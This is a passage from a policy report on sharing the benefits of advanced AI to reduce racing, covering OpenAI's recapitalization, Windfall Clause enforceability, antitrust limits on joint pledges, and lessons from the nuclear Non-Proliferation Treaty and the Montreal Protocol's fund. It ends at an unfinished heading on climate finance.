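OpenAI's profit cap was legally binding, but it could be removed because the parties able to enforce it agreed to the change. Investors stood to gain from removing it, and the nonprofit accepted shares in exchange for its claim to profits above the cap. The nonprofit held that claim for the public's benefit, but the public was not a party to the agreement and had no vote.

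State officials did have a say, since they supervise charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year negotiating with OpenAI. Delaware then formally stated that it did not object, in return for changes to governance and safety (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

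But the agreement sets no minimum for the Foundation's giving and contains no promise that the Foundation will keep its 26 percent. It also binds only OpenAI and the state, so someone who thought the Foundation was spending too slowly would have to persuade the Attorney General to act.

One clear advantage of shares over a promise of future profits is that the charity already owns them. Under a Windfall Clause, the distributor would have to collect its money from a company that had just become extremely rich. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a legal project that its author shelved in 2023, suggests this might be very difficult under English law. A bare promise to make a gift isn't enforceable, although the parties can fix that by signing a deed. The harder problem is the remedy, because ordinary damages probably wouldn't make up for the distributor's loss, and in many situations it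 couldn't get a court order forcing the company to keep its promise.

A contract can ban the avoidance tricks its drafters foresee, but a company with this much at stake would look for others. American contract law implies a duty of good faith, which should block some of these manoeuvres. English courts rarely imply one, and in one case the Court of Appeal held that an express good-faith clause covered only two parts of the contract. The post therefore recommends stating the purpose of the pledge at the start and banning specific tricks. For instance, the company might have to give a day's notice before exchanging rights in its AI for shares in another firm, so that the distributor had time to seek an injunction. These terms would not help if the company accidentally put the AI beyond the reach of the pledge before anyone knew its value.

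### When rivals sign together

Getting every competitor to sign a pledge could cause trouble under competition law. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains that the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The rule also applies to American and Chinese companies with customers in Europe, and the United States has a similar law. Hua and Belfield think companies can cooperate on safety without serious legal trouble if they structure the arrangement carefully, partly because European law exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm.

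A Windfall Clause is formally a contract between one company and one distributor, but competition authorities can also act against informal coordination between companies. In Britain, even a public announcement may count if it makes a company's future conduct more predictable to its rivals. *England & Wales & Windfalls* calls this reading of the clause a stretch, but warns that it becomes more plausible in an AI race. A company that has pledged its profits has less to reinvest in research, so its competitors are under slightly less pressure. If the authority objected, the pledges would be void, and the company that won the race could keep all its profits.

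The pledge is useful for safety because it relaxes competition, which is also what a regulator might object to. The post advises companies to ask the British authority for informal advice before signing, and not to publicise their signatures or encourage rivals to sign. But a pledge can't reassure anyone who doesn't know about it. The assurance contract that Bova and colleagues propose, which takes effect only when every competitor has signed, would need even more open coordination. Companies that wanted one would be wise to get regulators' approval first, or to ask governments to impose the same terms on all of them by law.

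### Public funds and foreign rivals

Governments can take a share of AI companies' wealth without relying on voluntary pledges. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay each American a $1,000 dividend every year, according to Tom's Hardware. That implies paying out about 5 percent of the fund each year.

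OpenAI prefers a voluntary version. Its April policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), offered "early and exploratory" ideas, including a public wealth fund, as The Decoder reported. In July the company was discussing giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation (The Next Web, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped that other developers would give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. OpenAI has not made clear where its 5 percent would come from. If it came out of the Foundation's 26 percent stake, the charity would lose nearly a fifth of its holding, while the other shareholders would keep all of theirs.

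A public stake in an AI company could weaken regulation. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A stake that size would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow, when the same government may have to decide whether the company's next model is too dangerous to release.

Sanders's version might still ease the race inside the United States. A fund that owned half of every leading American developer would gain little when one of them beat another, and its voting shares would let it tell them all to take more time. But it would lose if a Chinese company beat them all. Chinese developers and their government get nothing from a dividend paid to Americans, so they have as much reason to hurry as before, and perhaps more if the fund makes the US government more eager to win.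 The Foundation's medical research could do slightly better, because a treatment for Alzheimer's disease would help Chinese patients too, though it would probably reach them whether or not China's developers slowed down.

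## Civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up weapons

Governments have long used nuclear diplomacy to offer other countries benefits in return for restraint. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, most of the world renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and countries with nuclear industries promised to help the rest use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming. Scholars still disagree about whether this help did much to persuade countries to renounce weapons, and whether it gave some countries the means to build a bomb.

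### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations, US President Eisenhower (1953) warned that the knowledge of nuclear weapons held by a few nations would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to peaceful uses, above all generating electricity where power was scarce. The nuclear powers could no longer use the material they gave away in bombs. Eisenhower thought the plan could start without the suspicion that any worldwide inspection system would arouse.

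According to Milestone Documents' *Atoms for Peace Speech*, the United Nations approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency opened the following year. But the nuclear powers never gave it enough nuclear material to shrink their arsenals, and it became best known for inspections.

The treaty began as a plan to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, without offering benefits in return. By the end of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons to countries without them. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), whose formal model of technology sharing draws on this history, countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that some of them could build one within a decade. Washington and Moscow started revising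 the draft in the second half of 1967, added guarantees on peaceful technology, and won the General Assembly's approval in June 1968.

Bargaining over benefits therefore delayed the treaty by a year and a half at most, and the negotiators spent part of that time on other disputes. A quicker treaty without the objectors would have left out the countries whose membership mattered most.

Swango (2014), cited by Stafford and Trager, denies that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. The United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced weapons, and it was willing to share technology with some that did not join. But Swango also writes that non-aligned countries and the superpowers' allies refused to join unless they got something in exchange. The promise of technology seems to have helped persuade countries to sign, even if American officials didn't consider it an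 obligation.

These are the main terms, from UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office.

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| I | States that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 | No transfer of nuclear weapons to anyone, and no help for other states in making them |
| II | All other members | No making or acquiring of nuclear weapons |
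| III | All other members, and anyone who supplies them | Inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use; no exports without inspection |
| IV | All members | A right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to facilitate exchange |
| VI | All members | Negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | All members | Withdrawal at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests |

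The treaty now has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### How inspections and technical cooperation work

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of every gain, loss and transfer. Inspectors check the accounts against what they find on site. They weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to notice in time if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

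Inspections work only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced an additional protocol, under which a country reports more of its activities and opens more places to inspectors at short notice, but countries can decline to sign it. When the agency's board finds a breach, it can report the country to the UN Security Council and suspend the agency's help.

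That help, called technical cooperation, consists mainly of training, equipment and expert advice for uses such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. In 2024 the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly European states, counted 146 countries that had taken part, 35 of them among the world's least developed. But the sums are small compared with the billions that a single large power reactor costs. The United Kingdom's *National Statement for Main Committee 3* (2026) describes the country as a leading supporter and puts its extra contributions since 2022 at just over £25 million.

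Countries get reactors through commercial deals with one another, which are only loosely tied to treaty membership. *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered for Russia at the treaty's 2026 review conference, says that more than 20 Russian-designed units were under construction abroad, including four in Egypt and four in India. Egypt is a member of the treaty, but India is not. The IAEA's technical cooperation is also open to any member of the agency, including Pakistan and Israel, which, like India, are outside the treaty.

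### Whether the help won restraint

According to figures Stafford and Trager cite, nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. But the low count doesn't show how much civilian assistance contributed.

Many members had neither the industry to make a bomb nor an enemy that might give them reason to build one, so civilian nuclear help did not change their decision. West Germany and Japan could have built one, but the United States had promised to protect them and backed that promise with its nuclear weapons. They therefore had less need of their own, regardless of any offer of reactors.

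South Korea had the same protection but started a weapons programme in the 1970s anyway. It arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, then dropped the purchase in 1976 under heavy American pressure. The pressure worked partly because South Korea wanted American support for its power reactors. The effect of assistance is hard to separate from the effects of alliance and pressure here, because past help gave the United States something to withdraw. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues more generally that a country with an energy programme has more to lose from sanctions.

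Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was an important factor in Egypt's and Ukraine's decisions to forgo nuclear weapons. Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981, when it was hoping to buy Western reactors. Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and sent them to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, American money, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Ukraine received the fuel, which nobody could take back once it was used. But it had no way to enforce the assurances, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

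North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union was promising it power reactors that never arrived. In 1994 the United States offered two reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium production. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Neither reactor was finished, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Gibbons (2020), quoted by Stafford and Trager, finds that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join the treaty once most major suppliers had made joining a condition of sale. This is the most direct evidence that assistance mattered, because it links the offer to countries' decisions. The number of nuclear-armed states doesn't show that link. But a country that joined to get a reactor might never have built a bomb anyway. Assistance probably persuaded more countries to join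 and gave suppliers leverage, while security guarantees probably did more to restrain the allies most able to build weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not slow the United States and the Soviet Union, which went on deploying more long-range warheads for most of the Cold War. It did limit how many countries entered the nuclear race, so it is evidence that sharing can win support for common rules, but it provides little evidence about whether sharing leads the front-runners to slow down.

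### India's test and the controls that followed

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier secured international inspections. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. India built its own plant to extract the plutonium, using a chemical process that American scientists had published in the years after Eisenhower's speech.

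In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. The idea was respectable at the time, since engineers hoped to use nuclear blasts for jobs like digging canals. Article V of the NPT promised members a share in the benefits of such explosions but left the explosives with the nuclear-weapon states, because they could also be used as weapons.

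Canada cut off nuclear cooperation. The main supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published a list of items that its members would export only under safeguards. A buyer could still put an imported reactor under inspection and run a secret or uninspected programme beside it. In 1992 the group closed this gap by requiring most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

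The controls made India's programme slower and more expensive but did not end it, and India tested weapons again in 1998. Ten years later the American government, which wanted closer ties with India, persuaded the suppliers to exempt India from their 1992 rule. India can now import reactors while keeping its weapons and staying out of the treaty. Suppliers had mixed motives long before then. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000, and found that suppliers' strategic interests did much to explain who got help, while concern about proliferation explained very little.

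### Whether the help spread the means to build weapons

India could be an exception, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across many countries. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used records of cooperation agreements and found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to end up with a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. He argues that help leaves a country with trained scientists and useful equipment, so a weapons programme costs less if a later government feels threatened and wants one. This can happen even if the country had no plans for a bomb at the start. The link held even for training and for research or power reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

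The pattern has other possible explanations. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so the ambition may come before the assistance. Suppliers with strategic motives may also favour countries in dangerous regions, which have more reason to want weapons whether or not they get help. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but can't remove them. Signed agreements are also a rough measure of assistance, because some led to working reactors and others to nothing.

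*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), published in the journal *International Security*, contains four scholars' responses to Fuhrmann and his reply. Kroenig had already studied a narrower set of transfers, which he called sensitive assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. France gave such assistance to Israel, and China gave it to Pakistan.

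If Kroenig is right, suppliers can share reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold a few technologies, but if Fuhrmann is right, the reactors and the training carry some of the risk too. India's case supports Fuhrmann's view, since CIRUS was a research reactor and India built the extraction plant itself.

Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied IAEA assistance, which is part of the treaty's own bargain. They found that countries receiving technical cooperation related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Most of the agency's work in medicine and farming has little to do with making fuel, so the result supports screening projects more than stopping them.

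Miller is more reassuring. He argues that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons between 1954 and 2000. He accepts that a programme adds technical ability, but argues that it also attracts foreign monitoring and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. A summary of his research, *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), reports that more than 15 countries have pursued weapons since the first power reactor started up. Only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan did so after beginning an energy programme, and of those five, only India and Pakistan have built a bomb.

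Far fewer countries had energy programmes than lacked them, so five out of more than 15 can still mean that countries with one were more likely to start a weapons programme. Suppose 30 countries had an energy programme and 120 did not. Five weapons programmes among the 30 would be one in six, while ten among the 120 would be one in twelve. *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, a critic's article in CleanTechnica, quotes a similar comparison from Miller's own article. If an energy programme means a power reactor in operation or under construction, countries with one were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in any given year. But with so few cases, one or two countries can change the result a lot. If two of the five in the invented example had not started weapons programmes, the rates would be one in ten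 and one in twelve.

Fuhrmann and Miller also measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for training and research reactors, while Miller looks at programmes to generate electricity. Research help could spread the means to build weapons even if power stations, which are large and depend on foreign suppliers, do not. Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann also found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. Some of them may have joined because they had no such plans. Still, the findings fit the history of CIRUS, where the help came with a promise but no inspections or agreed penalty for breaking it.

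### The dispute over Article IV

Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided it complies with Articles I and II. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Governments disagree about whether this covers enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and a bomb typically uses about 90 percent. The same machines can produce both, and most of the effort needed to reach 90 percent goes into reaching the first 5 percent. A country can therefore get close to a bomb while enriching uranium legally.

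Iran regards enrichment as a right. At the 2026 conference, Najafi claimed an "inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle" and accused Western states of using safeguards to force countries to give it up (*Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, 2026). Kondratenkov, speaking for Russia, argued that the treaty does not limit how much nuclear material members may produce or how highly they may enrich it, as long as the material stays under safeguards and out of weapons.

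The United States comes closer to treating help as a reward. Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, said that Iran had enriched uranium to a level with no credible civilian use and had denied inspectors critical access or information for nearly a year. The IAEA had twice found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Yeaw announced a programme, run with Britain, to help "responsible NPT States" prepare for nuclear power. American negotiators have sometimes asked for more than the treaty requires. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, describes deals in which the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed to forgo making nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation.

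The treaty supports part of each case. It sets no limit on enrichment, so Iran and Russia are right that a member in good standing may enrich uranium under inspection. But it doesn't entitle that member to other countries' help, so suppliers can decline to sell an enrichment plant without denying that a country may build one. The treaty doesn't specify who decides when a breach is serious enough to suspend the right. Calling the benefit inalienable made the treaty more attractive to join, but it also gives a country accused of cheating a legal argument for keeping the benefit.

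### Disarmament and the 2026 review conference

The countries without weapons were also promised progress on disarmament, but on much looser terms than those they accepted themselves. Article III gives a new member 18 months from the start of talks to bring its safeguards agreement into force, while Article VI, on disarmament, has no deadline, inspectors or penalty. The treaty originally had a 25-year term, which gave these countries a chance to demand progress as a condition of renewal, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. Najafi complained that a resolution on the Middle East that was essential to that deal remains unfulfilled after 31 years.

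Members review the treaty about every five years, and the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row that failed to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already forbids this for every member without nuclear weapons, including Iran. But Iran refused to be singled out, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The attacks make it harder to persuade other governments that accepting inspections will make them safer, although Iran had been obstructing the inspectors.

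The conference might have failed over disarmament anyway. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February, leaving them without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to weaken the text on their own obligations. The final version called for "constructive dialogue". The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut from the draft, including references to the urgency of disarmament and to a halt in producing fissile material.

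BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* argues that the nuclear powers now treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate matters, although other countries accepted non-proliferation in return for disarmament. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty has lost a great deal of goodwill through decades of disappointment over disarmament, but it remains in force, its inspections continue, and only North Korea has left so far.

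### What is different about AI

Nuclear suppliers can often separate the useful part of the technology from the most dangerous part. The Emirates, for example, can generate nuclear power without an enrichment plant. A general-purpose AI model is harder to divide, because the knowledge that helps a researcher develop a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen. The treaty's members also gave up a weapon that already existed and whose effects they understood. A government that agreed to stay out of advanced AI would give up something of unknown value while those in the lead were still developing it.

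A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, and often foreign parts and expertise, so a supplier can punish a breach long after the sale by withholding them. Monitored access to an AI model gives its provider similar leverage, but open weights do not. Even computing equipment would keep working for years after a supplier stopped selling it. In *Chips for Peace*, an AI proposal inspired by the nuclear bargain, O'Keefe (2024) warns that a country might leave such an agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received.

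Inspection would be harder too. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and take large plants to produce. If 8 kilograms of plutonium leave a store, an inspector who weighs what remains and checks it against the accounts has a chance of noticing. An AI model is a set of files, and someone can copy them without altering the originals and have the copy running in another country before anyone else knows it exists. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that run the largest models, but they couldn't tell from the count which models the chips were running.

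## The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries

The fund attached to the ozone treaty pays developing countries to replace a dangerous technology with a safer one. This avoids the risk nuclear suppliers took in sharing technology that could also help a country build a bomb. The treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty has 198 members, which have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

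### Limits first, money later

The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the late 1990s. A developing country could delay these steps by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person and stayed below that level. Members also promised to help developing countries get substitutes, but the text did not specify an amount of money.

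Trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the treaty. By 1990 members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, and most members would then have to ban imports of those from non-members too. A non-member could avoid these bans only by showing that it was keeping to the treaty's limits on the chemicals.

The treaty took effect in January 1989 without China or India. It needed only 11 ratifications, provided they covered two-thirds of world consumption. By June 1990 it had about 60 members, which accounted for over 90 percent of production and consumption, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). China and India mattered mainly because of what they might produce later. Together they had more than a third of the world's people,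 and most of their households had no refrigerator yet.

### What China and India wanted

Developing countries came to the June 1990 meeting in London asking for money to cover the cost of switching from ozone-destroying chemicals, and for access to the substitutes on fair terms. One delegate complained that the treaty expected them to hold their use of the chemicals 70 percent below that of developed countries. Another pointed out that rich countries were passing laws to stop exports of ozone-destroying technology while saying they could not guarantee exports of safe technology. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, later told parliament that technology transfer and how to pay for it had divided the two sides (Rajya Sabha (1990)).

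The donors also set conditions. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least $9 million over three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. One large contributor supported the programme provided that it used existing international agencies and created no new bureaucracy. Its delegate added that the programme should not set a precedent for other negotiations.

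The resulting London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund. The amended text, published as *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987), commits members to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair terms, which is weaker than a guarantee. But it acknowledges that developing countries' compliance will depend on the money and technology they receive. If a country can't meet its limits because it hasn't received enough help, it can notify the secretariat, and the other members cannot begin non-compliance proceedings until they have met to consider the case.

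India's delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns, and both she and China's delegate promised to recommend it at home. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The argument over money did not delay the first limits, which were already in force. The London meeting tightened them, replacing the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The amendment came into force late because countries were slow to ratify it, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*, but an interim fund had been operating since January 1991.

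### How the fund decides what to pay

Developed countries pay into the fund in proportion to their contributions to the United Nations budget. An executive committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the spending. If members can't reach consensus on the fund's budget or policies, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries, so neither group can outvote the other.

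The World Bank and UN agencies prepare the projects. At its third meeting, the fund's committee surprised these agencies by rejecting all their work programmes as confused and overlapping (DeSombre, 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). The fund's own staff later took over much of the checking and began sending weak proposals back before the committee saw them.

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the difference between what a country spends to comply and what it would have spent anyway. In an invented example, a refrigerator factory uses 60 tonnes of CFCs a year and is one-quarter foreign-owned.

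| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $700,000 |
| Less the part that only increases output | −$100,000 |
| Dearer chemicals during the changeover | +$150,000 |
| Agreed extra cost | $750,000 |
| Less the foreign owner's quarter | −$187,500 |
| Grant | $562,500 |

The committee also sets a ceiling for each industry. The factory's extra cost is $12.50 for each kilogram of CFCs it stops using, under the $13.76 limit the committee adopted for household refrigerators in 1995.

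When a country misses its targets, a committee of other members reviews its case. The committee usually starts by asking for a plan to catch up and offering help. If that fails, members can issue a caution and then suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its access to the fund. Russia, which was not eligible for the fund, missed the 1996 deadline for developed countries. Members restricted its CFC exports while donors helped pay to close its factories, and CFC production there ended in 2000.

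### Closing India's CFC factories

The fund's money could be slow to arrive, as it was in India. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, an Indian critique from 1997, put the cost of the country's phase-out plan at about $1.6 billion and the sum approved by then at about $24 million. Indian producers also couldn't get a licence to make HFC-134a, the leading substitute for CFCs in refrigerators, and without one they couldn't submit a proposal to convert their plants. According to India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*, some foreign companies would share their methods only in return for a majority stake in the Indian business.

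In 1999 the fund and India agreed on a simpler plan, which was to pay the producers to close. India would cut production from 22,588 tonnes that year to 11,294 in 2005 and to zero in 2010. The fund would pay $82 million, or about $3,600 for each tonne of annual production, in yearly instalments. Auditors checked each year's output before the next payment. India stopped making CFCs for general use in August 2008, 17 months early.

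Paying in instalments protected both sides. If India had missed a target, the fund could have held back the next payment, and if the payments had stopped, India could have stopped closing factories.

### What the fund has spent

Donors contributed about $2 billion between 1991 and 2005, according to *The Montreal Protocol partnerships 2005* (2005), and the total has since reached roughly $5 billion. Donors have not always paid on time. Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reported in 1992 that France, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain were behind on their first two years' payments. Thatcher's government had made Britain's offer, and her successor's government was late in paying it.

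The fund now spends much of its money on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and members agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to cut them. Almost all members have met their first targets under it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier rounds. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the fund will have roughly 40 to 55 percent of that. Many delegates thought the sum too small, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The United States had argued that the previous round, worth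 almost $1 billion, was too large and that the committee would approve little more than half of it for use, according to EIA, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime. The $335 million left over gives that argument some support. By then 176 of the 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to a later allAfrica count.

### Whether the money made the difference

Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology transfer. China and India both stayed out until the fund existed, which fits this explanation. But the trade limits were also tightening in those years. The import ban on the chemicals had just begun and the ban on products containing them was about to follow, so the dates alone can't separate the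 effect of the fund from that of the trade limits.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that the payments and the trade limits worked together. Suppose switching away from CFCs costs a country 10 and its own share of the benefit is 3. It would need a payment of 7 to make joining worthwhile. If staying out also cost it 5 in lost trade, a payment of 2 would be enough. The Multilateral Fund promised to cover the whole extra cost, so in this example the country would gain by joining and lose by refusing.

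Threats of trade restrictions often fail because carrying them out hurts the country that made them. Barrett thinks the ozone threat was credible because members had their own reason to block imports from factories that ignored the limits and undercut domestic producers. The threat also grew stronger as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer places to sell. Ulrich Wagner tested part of this explanation in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2016, using the dates countries ratified the treaty. He found that each new member made joining more attractive to the rest. Either trade limits or a growing market for substitutes would produce that pattern.

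Taiwan couldn't join the treaty or receive any money from the fund, yet it phased out CFCs on the developed countries' timetable. Its economy depended on selling manufactured goods to members, so the trade limits alone probably gave it enough reason to comply.

Rich countries acted first for reasons other than the fund and the trade limits. Barrett cites American government estimates from the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. The same estimates put the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, and about $3.6 trillion if they all did. American producers supported a treaty because, DeSombre explains, they expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. Some were also developing substitutes and looked forward to selling them abroad.

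The producers' interest helped create the treaty, but it also made the technology harder to share, as Indian companies found when they asked for licences. Substitutes were much cheaper than many people had feared, which kept the cost of helping developing countries manageable.

The money probably mattered most after countries had joined. As late as 2000, DeSombre considered it an open question whether the large developing countries would give up the chemicals. The agreements to close factories in China and India were new then, and both countries later met their deadlines.

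### The return of CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production at the time. EIA investigators then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

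A second group, led by Matthew Rigby, used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. The payments closed the factories officials knew about, but opening a secret one could still be profitable. China cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

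Scientists caught the breach because CFC-11 drifts across borders, which let them measure it from stations in neighbouring countries without needing China's permission or relying on its reports. Even so, the rise went on for about five years before anyone announced it, and much of it remains untraced because many regions have no stations nearby.

Measurements of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants, still imply higher emissions than countries report. At the November 2026 meeting, members discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the global South, but couldn't agree on the terms for host countries.

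### What a similar fund could do for AI

Advanced AI, like CFCs, has few suppliers. A handful of companies design and make the best chips, and not many more build the leading models, so the countries that host them could withhold both from governments that rejected common safety rules. But the ozone treaty could start without China because it already covered over 90 percent of the industry. An AI agreement without China would leave out one of the two main competitors, and China can make its own chips and models.

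The most capable AI also lacks the kind of substitute that CFCs had. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, while a government that settled for a weaker but safer model might fall behind its rivals in science or war. The leaders in AI also have less reason to act alone. The United States stood to gain by cutting CFCs whatever others did, but in the race model, a company that slows down by itself may lose. Secret training runs would be harder to detect than CFC emissions, because they release nothing that a station in the next country could measure.

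The idea of paying extra costs is easier to apply to AI. An accountant could estimate the cost of testing models before release, protecting their files from theft and hosting inspectors, and a fund could reimburse poorer countries for it, as the Multilateral Fund reimburses a refrigerator factory. That could help spread safety rules among countries that are not competing for the lead. It would do much less to persuade a country that is competing to stop, because nobody can put an agreed price on what it would lose.

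## Disputes over who pays in the climate talks

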